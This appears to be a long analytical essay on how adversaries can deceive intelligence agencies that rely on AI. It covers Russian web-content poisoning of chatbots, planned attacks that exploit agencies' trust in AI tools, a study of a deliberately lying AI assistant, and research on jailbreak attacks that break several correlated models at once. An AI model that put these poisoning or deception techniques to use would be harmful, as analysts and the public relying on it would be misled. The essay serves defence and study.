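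NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) brought the network to wide attention. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on the network's sites.

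A third of the prompts were written to elicit misinformation, so the 33% rate doesn't describe ordinary use. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and added only a warning to be cautious. And a repeated claim may not have come from Pravda, because Pravda publishes nothing original.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, made some of these objections and ran their own test. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. They also found links to the Pravda network in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those cited the links to support the claim.

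All 34 came from ten narrowly worded prompts, and none from the three broader ones about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than successful grooming. They argued that if the network had shaped the models more generally, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of prompts. Three broad prompts are limited evidence for that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the hot-dog page and the software flaws.

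The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. Publishing false stories where nobody else has written anything is exactly how retrieval poisoning works, whether or not the publisher planned it that way. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their results count mainly against the idea that sheer volume has changed what chatbots say about everything. (Pravda's articles have also reached Common Crawl, as DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found, so some may have entered training data.)

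Their reassurance also applies less to an intelligence agency than to the public. They reason that users run into trouble only if they ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics, and that few people do, but analysts ask such questions every day.

The evidence that Russia intends to influence AI systems is stronger than the evidence that it has succeeded. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, Bloomberg obtained documents in which the Social Design Agency planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. This agency is a sanctioned Russian firm separate from Pravda's operator. Such plans may be exaggerated, since Alyukov and colleagues note that those running Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

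### Measurements from 2026

Chatbots did fairly well on prominent news stories in a July 2026 test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots, based on recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran that NewsGuard had collected. The chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, so an analyst who switched back to a search engine would not necessarily be safer. But NPR asked its questions in English, and it cites research in *Nature* that found models more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese.

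Sheer volume seems to matter little. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing Pravda in only two of 30 queries, although Pravda's German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

The results were much worse when researchers deliberately chose data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. That figure includes answers that attributed the claim to Moscow and warned that it was unconfirmed, as an analyst would want. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of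 all its answers). When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from a plain yes to saying there was no evidence.

GDI tried blocking a list of 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's search results. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. This may be because the same claims also appear on sites that aren't on the list, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

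The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 52% of answers rejected the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning about the source. At least one was a small, older model that OpenAI has since retired, so current products may do better.

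The organisation's material reached the models through many web addresses. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the Demos research, counted 437 different links across sites that supported one another. A draft assessment that cites five web pages may therefore rest on a single Russian source, and an analyst who only counts the links would think the assessment was well confirmed.

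## How an adversary can plan around an agency's reliance

Repeating a claim at hundreds of web addresses works only on analysts who don't trace it to its origin, so an adversary gains a lot from knowing how an agency uses its AI tools and how its staff check them. The adversary can shape what material reaches the system without breaking into anything.

Weinbaum and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2018), in *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, predicted that altered data would create new openings for deception and that "Counter-AI will become prevalent". Shanahan ran Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven system.

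### How the planning could work

An adversary would first find out which tool the agency uses. Officials, suppliers and courts publish much of this information. Anyone who followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic learned that Maven had used Claude and that staff were trying ChatGPT and Grok in its place.

The adversary then needs a model to practise on, and can buy access to the commercial version of the agency's model or download a similar one. Some attacks that work on one model also work on others. The practice model won't match the agency's system exactly, since the agency adds its own instructions and documents. The adversary also can't see the system's answers, so it may have to infer them from what the agency's side does next.

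*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published in War on the Rocks, gives an example of learning from an enemy's reaction to false information. In January 2025, the command post of a veteran who served on the Ukrainian side, near Pokrovsk, didn't know who held a certain trench. He knew Russian forces were listening, so he made a radio call pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out to search it, apparently with a prisoner. The call fooled people rather than software, but a foreign service could test an AI-assisted agency the same way, by releasing a small false item and watching whether patrols or public statements change.

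An adversary can quickly find out what a system misses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained a system to detect people approaching a squad by having Marines walk around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him. The system had learned what a walking person looks like, so it missed people who looked or moved differently.

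The story comes from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who said the result didn't indicate what AI could do by 2023. DARPA told Business Insider that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a much harder setting. The test is therefore poor evidence of how often current systems fail, but it shows that people can beat a detector without seeing its code if they can guess what its training left out.

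The adversary's last step is to wait until staff check the tool less, either because it has been right for a long time or because a crisis leaves them no time. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) describes a simulation of a person working through ten tasks with an AI system that an attacker could corrupt on any task. The person relied on the AI until bad results pushed trust below a threshold. In the main set-up, two attacks did more damage than a larger number, because repeated errors made the person ignore the AI. The two attacks worked best when they were far apart, with accurate results in between to restore trust.

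The simulation's trust formula shows why one error may not be enough of a warning. Trust starts at 0.8, the simulated person stops relying on the AI when it falls below 0.7, and each new result makes up a fifth of the updated value. If a bad result scores 0.15 and a good one 0.85 (the midpoints of the simulation's ranges), one bad result lowers trust to 0.67, and one good result brings it back to about 0.71. After two bad results in a row, trust needs three good ones to recover. No real people took part, so these numbers reflect the researchers' assumptions rather than the observed behavior of analysts.

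*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on 75 students. Teams of three answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant and divided points among themselves and the assistant based on whose answers they trusted. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that it could lie, and when it did, it backed a wrong answer from the team's most accurate player, so the team saw its best member and the assistant agree.

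The researchers built two versions of the attacker, and the one trained on data about how teams assign trust was more dangerous. Players gave the assistant's answers fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, but they learned the right answer after every round. An analyst's trust could fall much more slowly, because she may wait months to learn that an assessment was wrong, or never find out.

Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on inputs designed to mislead AI and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people using it.

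### Four things an adversary might want

An adversary that wants to hide something can try to make it look unlike anything the system has learned to recognise. In autumn 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with tyres laid across their wings. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane covered in this way, according to TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). She worried more that retraining a model might take six months, while the other side could put something else on the wings the next day.

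In June 2026, Russian military trucks in Ukraine began to appear with black-and-white stripes. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL in *Zebra Trucks* that the paint makes the trucks look different from the images used to train drone software. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrained the software on striped trucks.

An adversary can plant a false belief by making something false look like what the system or its users expect. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that Ukrainian volunteers build plywood howitzers for $500 to $600 each, and that Russia often attacks them with drones that cost about $35,000. One maker claims that a single decoy has survived at least 14 hits, which would have cost Russia about $490,000. The surroundings matter as much as the decoy itself, so crews add wheel ruts, ammunition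 crates and toilets.

A system that combines many sources makes this deception harder, because the photographs, radio traffic and supply records all have to agree. If they do, the system will find the confirmation and present it to the analyst. War on the Rocks links this kind of deception to the Soviet and Russian practice of *reflexive control*, which means feeding an opponent information chosen so that his own reasoning leads him to the decision you want. Strengthening a belief he already holds is easier than creating a new one. The lying assistant in the trivia game also strengthened an existing belief when it backed a player's mistake.

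An adversary can overload reviewers with false items even if each one fools them only briefly. Russia sends cheap decoys among its armed attack drones to overwhelm Ukrainian defences, according to an Associated Press investigation carried in ABC News' *Operation False Target*. The Ukrainian air force says that about half the drones in recent attacks are decoys and that they look the same as armed drones on its radars. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars.

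An adversary could overload an agency's reviewers with false flags. Suppose the reviewers can examine 72 flagged reports a day and normally receive 60 genuine ones. If an adversary causes another 60 false flags a day, the reviewers must leave 48 of the 120 reports unopened. If they can't tell which reports are genuine before opening them, they will miss an average of 24 genuine reports a day, even if they correctly reject every false one they open.

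Finally, an adversary may want the agency to distrust and abandon a sound tool. In the simulation, repeated errors defeated the attacker's purpose because the person stopped listening to the AI, but this adversary would count that as success. It could cause a few embarrassing mistakes just before a crisis, leaving the agency with work it no longer has enough staff to do by hand. Even a rumour that someone had planted a backdoor might be enough, because nobody can certify that a model has none and the agency would find the rumour hard to disprove.

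Suppose a tool gets 40 outputs in 1,000 wrong and staff working by hand would get 80 wrong. If an adversary causes ten more errors, the tool will get 50 wrong, which is still better than the staff would do. But staff will remember the ten, especially if they appear in the press, and people already often reject good advice from algorithms. An agency can protect itself by judging the tool on a random sample of its work instead of on errors that an adversary may have chosen. If the sample shows that the tool now does worse than staff would by hand, the agency should stop using it, whatever the cause.

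### What the public record shows

The table sorts these claims by the kind of evidence that supports them. A dash means none of the cases above provides that kind of evidence.

| Aim | Observed operations | Tests and simulations | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide something | Tyres on bombers, stripes on trucks | Eight Marines evaded a DARPA prototype | Other recognition tools have similar gaps |
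| Plant a false belief | Plywood guns, the fake radio call | An AI assistant misled student teams | A state could shape an assessment through an agency's tool |
| Overload reviewers | Decoy drones | – | False flags could crowd out genuine reports |
| Discredit a sound tool | – | Simulated users dropped an AI after repeated errors | An adversary could stage errors before a crisis |

The operations are real, but they are weak evidence about AI. TWZ's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* calls the tactic's effectiveness unknown, and the experts who discuss the stripes predict an effect but don't measure it. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist, notes that people still fly most combat drones remotely, so a plywood gun that attracted a drone may well have fooled a human operator. The veteran who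 made the radio call now runs a company that develops decoys, yet he concedes that their effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

None of these operations shows a state studying an intelligence agency's own AI tool and changing an assessment through it. The Social Design Agency's plan to influence AI platforms comes closer, but it was only a plan, and it concerned public chatbots. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024), a master's thesis on attacks against automated intelligence work, points out that much of the relevant data is classified. A successful deceiver also has reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never find out. The thin record therefore doesn't show whether such operations are rare or common.

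Armed forces think deception is worth investing in. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

### An inspection game

A small game-theory model with invented numbers illustrates how checking and deception affect each other. An agency receives items through its AI system and decides whether to check each one against independent evidence. A check lowers the agency's payoff by *c* and, by assumption, always detects a deception. A missed deception lowers the agency's payoff by *L*. The adversary decides whether to deceive the agency. If it does, it gains *G* when the agency doesn't check and loses *P* when the agency does. Each cell gives the agency's payoff first and the adversary's second.

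| | Adversary deceives | Adversary does not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Agency checks | −*c*, −*P* | −*c*, 0 |
| Agency does not check | −*L*, *G* | 0, 0 |

Neither side can settle on a single course of action, as long as a missed deception would hurt the agency more than a check costs. If the agency always checked, the adversary would never deceive, so the agency could save money by stopping. The adversary would then always deceive, and the agency would have to start checking again. In equilibrium, each side acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

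If the agency checks with probability *q*, the adversary's average gain from deceiving is:

*(1 − q) × G − q × P*

The adversary's expected gain from deceiving is zero when the agency checks a fraction *q = G/(G + P)* of items, where *G* is the adversary's gain if the deception goes undetected and *P* is its penalty if caught. If the adversary deceives with probability *p* and each undetected deception loses the agency *L*, the agency loses an average of *p × L* per item by not checking and *c* by checking. These are equal when *p = c/L*. With *G* = 4, *P* = 1, *c* = 1 and *L* = 100, the agency checks 80% of items and the adversary deceives in 1% of them. The agency loses an average of 1 per item.

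A manager at this agency would see that 99 of every 100 checks find nothing and might cut checking from 80% to 70% to save money. The adversary's average gain from deceiving would then rise from zero to 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so it would do best by deceiving every time. The agency's average cost would rise from 1 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7. Deception was rare because the agency checked so often, so its rarity did not justify checking less.

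The agency does better if it can commit to checking just over 80% of items. At 81%, the adversary loses 0.05 on average by deceiving, so it stops, and the agency loses only 0.81 per item. The agency can announce the rate as long as it keeps secret which items it will check. Fan and colleagues likewise suggest randomised cross-checks, so that an attacker can't predict when people will rely on the AI without verifying its output. The main difficulty is continuing to fund the checks after a year in which they have found nothing.

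Checking deters an adversary less when it loses little by being caught, as when an analyst spots a false web page it has posted. If that loss, *P*, is 0.1 instead of 1, the agency would have to check about 98% of items. The agency would do better to reduce *G*, the adversary's gain from a successful lie, for example by refusing to let any key judgment rest on a single retrieved claim. *G* can also change over time. If a lie about the fuel depot is worth 99 to the neighbouring state in the week before an attack, and *P* is 1, the agency has to check 99% of such items that week, just when its staff are busiest.

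The model optimistically assumes that a check always works. If a check catches only 70% of deceptions, the adversary gains 0.5 on average even when the agency checks everything, the same as if the agency checked 70% of items perfectly. The invented agency from earlier sections, which rechecks only six of its 120 AI-assisted assessments a day, would hardly deter an adversary with these payoffs. The model also assumes that both sides know the payoffs, which no real agency does, so its percentages are not a guide to how many checks to make.

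### People have always been deceived

One could object that none of this is new. *War and the long tradition of deception* (Larson, 2022) recounts how Confederate troops in the American Civil War painted logs black to look like cannons. Before the D-Day landings, the Allies set up a fake army group in Britain with dummy tanks and aircraft. The BBC reports that a decoy in Ukraine fooled even a visiting commander on the same side, who asked who had ordered the howitzers there.

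The reply is right that an agency can't escape deception by going back to people. AI may also catch some tricks that people miss. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately dismiss a plain inflatable fighter jet, and that a good decoy would have to imitate the daily activity around a real one. Developers can also retrain a model and send the correction to every user, whereas each new generation of officers has to learn about decoys such as painted logs.

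Reliance on AI improves an adversary's odds of deceiving an agency. The adversary can test a trick a thousand times on a copy of a model before using it, which it can't do with a foreign general. One model may also serve thousands of analysts. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) warns that a misleading AI can cause the same error in many operators at once and leave them confident in it. Deceiving people without AI can also spread error widely, since a single believed report can mislead a whole headquarters, but analysts who look at the evidence separately have more chances to disagree.

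People and machines also tend to miss different things. Stripes that confuse a drone's software make a truck easier for a human pilot to see, and they do nothing against a thermal camera, as Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out. A disguise that has to beat all three is much harder to design, provided the pilot watches the whole road and not just the vehicles the software has marked.

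## Why several models can fail together

An agency might try to protect itself from AI errors by putting the same question to several models and comparing their answers. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Similarly, a disguise that has to fool a pilot, a thermal camera and a drone's software at once is hard to design because each of them works differently. If the models make the same mistakes, the agency has a *monoculture*, in which many users or systems rely on the same model or on models with the same weaknesses, and three matching answers may be little more reliable than one.

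The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, warned that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt whole sectors such as finance and healthcare. It added that there was little research on how to predict or prevent such failures.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose three models each get 5% of items wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that all three are wrong on the same item is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. At the invented agency that produces 120 AI-assisted assessments a day, this would happen about once every 67 days.

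Safety engineers distrust this calculation because supposedly separate parts often fail for one shared reason, such as a flood that reaches both the main pump and the spare. They call this *common-cause failure*. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the usual way to allow for it, which is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The engineer divides each part's failures into those that happen independently and those that hit the whole group at once. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction that hits the whole group. If each model's error rate is *p*, the chance that all three are wrong is roughly:

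*βp + ((1 − β)p)³*

With *p* at 5% and β at 30%, the first term is 1.5% and the second is about 0.004%. Their sum is about 120 times the figure for independent models, so the hypothetical agency would have nearly two such assessments a day instead of one every 67 days.

Adding a fourth or a tenth model would shrink the second term but leave the first at 1.5%, whereas halving β would halve the total. The 30% is only an illustration, and an agency would have to estimate β on its own material.

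Many systems take the majority answer, so they fail when at least two of the three models are wrong. That happens on 0.7% of items if the errors are independent and on about 1.9% if β is 30%. Voting among partly dependent models therefore still improves on a single model's 5% error rate, but by much less than it would if the errors were independent.

The software that combines the answers can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three language-model agents and adds a term for the voting rule. If the rule gives the wrong result on 1% of items, the system will be wrong at least that often, no matter how many agents vote. In the depot example, a program that treated "exercise" and "deployment" as the same answer would record agreement where there was none.

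### Where the shared causes come from

Models trained on the same data can lack the same knowledge. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by chance events during training from those caused by the data. Retraining from a new random start can fix the first kind but does little for the second.

Suppose one in 10,000 available examples shows tankers supplying a night exercise, and a developer randomly draws 20,000 examples for a training set. There is about a 14% chance that the set contains no such example, and every model trained on it may then fail to recognise such an exercise. Doubling the number of examples cuts the chance to about 2%, while training more models on the original set leaves it at 14%. Cohen and colleagues proved their results for simple yes-or-no classifiers. Language models are far more complicated, but their developers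 also share sources of training data, such as Common Crawl.

Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output, creates a more direct link between models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, two open-weight families from other companies. Outside developers have also trained open models from five companies on text attributed to Claude. An agency that chose three models with different names could be buying three that were all trained on the same model's output.

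Models with nothing else in common will still fail together if they read the same false material. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about shared search indexes, sensor feeds and software tools. If a shared translation program turns "exercise" into "deployment", three models that read the translation will probably all report a deployment. For that fault, β is close to 100%, whoever built the models. A badly worded instruction can have the same effect if the agency gives it to every model.

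Models can also pick up errors from each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) warns that agents working together tend to reinforce one another's mistakes and produce a false consensus. An agency can reduce this risk by collecting each model's answer before showing it the others' answers.

Shared infrastructure matters mainly for loss of service, as when the Cloudflare fault disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

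### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It uses answers from two public leaderboards. HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options.

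When two models both got a question wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. An agency that compares two models is warned of an error only when their answers differ, so at the HELM rate it would be warned about 40% of the questions that both got wrong.

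The random baseline overstates the excess agreement between models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people working separately would often choose the same one. But whatever the reason models choose the same wrong option, the agency gets no warning of the error.

Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. By the study's HELM estimates, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. An agency that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get models with unusually similar errors.

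In an unusual case on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A buyer who went by the suppliers' names would have counted them as separate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are both usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the researchers needed a measure that subtracts chance agreement. The basic form is:

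*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band, leaving out those from the same developer. More accurate models had more similar errors. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the pattern, and a different type of model architecture did not seem to be enough to break it. (They also found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, a problem for anyone who tests one model with another.)

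Both studies compared models in pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often an entire pool fails. All 67 frontier models missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2% (confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). An estimate based on correlations between pairs was only about 2.3%. An agency that tested its models two at a time could therefore badly underestimate the chance that all of them fail together.

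The effect disappeared on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, perhaps because at least one of 67 models will usually guess right from only a few options. The maths problems were not multiple-choice, and neither is a question such as why tankers are visiting a depot.

Errors in the tests' answer keys could inflate all these numbers, because good models may agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. This would affect the most accurate models most, so it could explain some of their apparent similarity. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the matches in Kim and colleagues' data appear across the whole range of models, including weak ones.

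### How much a vote adds

Engineers encountered this problem in ordinary software long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program and the system compares the results. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

Programs written by language models behave similarly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared code from twelve models. In groups of three, every model gained more from being combined with models of a different kind than with copies of itself. But the best pair was less reliable (97%) than the strongest model alone (98%).

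The loss can be larger when many models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

There is a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a vote. If *N* models vote and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, then:

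*effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand attempts would be worth only about 3.3. In the study, one model was told to approach maths problems in different ways to lower the correlation, but its results did not improve.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first, which is close to what a reviewer does when checking a judgment against its source. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

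Comparing a vote among models with the best single model is a hard test for the vote, because an agency can only choose the best model if it knows in advance which one that is. The model that does best on last year's questions may do badly in a new crisis, and a vote gives some protection against choosing the wrong one.

Disagreement among models can also be more useful than their majority answer. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, while the majority vote was wrong on 15.7%. At least one model was therefore right in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, and a rule that sent every question on which the models disagreed to a person would have flagged those cases. With 15 models, though, disagreements may be very common, and the agency would need enough people to examine them.

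Adding a different source also doesn't guarantee an agency useful variety. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired programs written by people with programs written by models. In one case, nearly all the pair's reliability came from the human's program, even though adding a small local model seemed to improve reliability by a factor of more than 2.9 million. The weak model failed so often and so randomly that its failures rarely coincided with those of the human's program. Pairing people with good commercial models worked better, and the researchers suspect that the two fail in complementary ways.

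### How many attacks break a pool

These studies count mistakes on ordinary questions, but an adversary looks for inputs that cause mistakes. The effort this takes depends partly on how many different attacks the adversary has to develop. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measure this with *systemic adversarial robustness*, the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a given share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool.

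Suppose one attack breaks five models in a pool of eight, and another breaks the remaining three. The score for the whole pool is 2 attacks ÷ 8 models, or 0.25. If each model needs its own attack, the score is 1. A low score means the models share weaknesses.

Finding the smallest set of attacks that breaks every model in the pool would take too long, so the researchers search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. The resulting number may be too high, because a better search might find a smaller set.

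The researchers first tried the measure on pools of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. It took more attacks to fool a pool with varied designs than one whose members differed only in their random starting values. They then trained all 20 of the varied programs on labels from a single teacher. After that, fewer attacks were enough to fool 85% of the pool. Each program on its own was still about as hard to fool as before, so a buyer who tested them one by one would have missed the change.

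The main experiments used open-weight language models. An attack succeeded if it got a model to comply with a harmful request, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 such requests. They trained each pool on text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed. The majority rows are the published scores multiplied by the pool size.

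| Models to compromise | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Four of six | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| All eight | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Five of eight | 2.72 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

After both rounds of training, a single attack was usually enough to break four of the six models, which would decide a majority vote. Five of the six belonged to the Qwen family, so the group was fairly uniform from the start. The group of eight models, which came from five suppliers, took more attacks to break at every stage, but shared training still reduced the number of attacks needed by 29%.

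The table reports one attack method, and a stronger one could lower all of these estimates. Shared training also made pools easier to break under other methods. The models were of modest size, and the attack used direct access to them, which an adversary would not normally have with a commercial model. The test measured refusals of harmful requests, and weaknesses there may not carry over to judging evidence about a fuel depot.

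Part of the decline may also come from individual models becoming weaker. In another pool of ten small models, robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1, while the average model's own robustness fell by 5.3%.

### The case for one combined system

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They write mainly about hiring, where critics fear that if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects will never find work. They answer that the number of jobs stays the same, so about as many people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm.

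Hedden and Raghavan's most relevant argument for an agency is that a single system, called an *ensemble*, can combine estimates from several models, and everyone can then use the result. They simulated 1,000 job candidates whose true quality varied with a standard deviation of 1. Each firm saw that quality with a random error whose standard deviation was 0.5. In one version all firms shared a single estimate, in another each had its own, and in a third they all used the average of the separate estimates. The average led to the best hiring, closely followed by the separate estimates, with the single shared estimate further behind.

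The ensemble is more accurate because random errors partly cancel. If each estimate has an error of 0.5, the average of 25 independent estimates has an error of 0.5 ÷ √25, or 0.1. If each desk at an agency kept its own model, it would use only one of those 25 estimates. A single system also makes some faults easier to trace and correct, because its results don't depend on interactions among many different systems.

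Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real models' errors are not independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the error of the average would be about 0.29 instead of 0.1. They also doubt that anyone could always build the ensemble, since it needs all the information the separate systems would have used.

One objection to sharing a system is that it may explore too little. A system that always picks what looks best may never try an option it underrated at the start, and so may never learn that it was wrong. For example, an agency's ranking model might place a new source's reports near position 4,000. If every desk uses that ranking, nobody reads the reports and nothing corrects the score. In simulations, separate systems explored better than one ordinary shared system, but an ensemble that pooled the separate systems' initial information chose better than they did and learned about as much.

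When firms share a hiring algorithm, some of them have to look further down its list because two firms can't hire the same person for the same job. This gives lower-ranked candidates a chance, but nothing similar stops every desk in an intelligence agency from overlooking the same report.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The errors in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations are random, and random errors tend to cancel, which helps the ensemble. But an adversary can look for cases where the errors don't cancel.

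If the three models from the beginning make independent errors, the chance that all three fail on an item is 0.0125%. An adversary who can try 100,000 false documents on copies of the models should find about 12 that fool all three, if the documents succeed at that rate. If β is 30%, it should find about 1,500, though it needs only one in either case. A low rate of joint failure on ordinary material is therefore weak protection against an adversary who can practise, unless the agency can make practice difficult by keeping its exact mix of models, instructions and documents secret.

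Hedden and Raghavan argue that an ensemble that averages several models' scores can discourage people from gaming the system. An applicant who learns to game one model raises only one of the scores, while an applicant who becomes better at the job raises them all. Whether that argument applies to a hostile state depends on how many of the models the same trick works on.

Suppose eight desks study the border. They can each use a different model, or all use one ensemble that follows the majority of the eight models. The adversary posts a document that makes tankers there look harmless. If the document fools only one model, the ensemble prevents the error that one desk would make with separate models. If it fools all eight, every desk is wrong either way.

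If a trick fools five of the eight models, separate models are better than an ensemble. The ensemble gives all eight desks the wrong answer, while separate models leave three desks with the right one, and those three can object if the desks compare conclusions. Hedden and Raghavan's reply therefore holds for tricks that exploit one model's peculiarities but not for those that work on most of the pool. Shared training seems to make the latter easier to find, since it cut the number of attacks needed to break five of eight models from 2.72 to 1.80.

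An agency could keep much of the benefit of both arrangements by having the ensemble report how its models' answers split. An analyst who sees that three of eight models classify the tankers' activity as preparation for an attack has a reason to check the sources. An average or a majority answer alone would hide the disagreement.

Choosing the models at random is less clearly useful. Suppose the system draws three of the eight for each question and follows their majority. A document that fools five of the eight would succeed 71% of the time, instead of always, as it would in a vote of all eight. But a document that fools only three, which would always lose that larger vote, would succeed 29% of the time.

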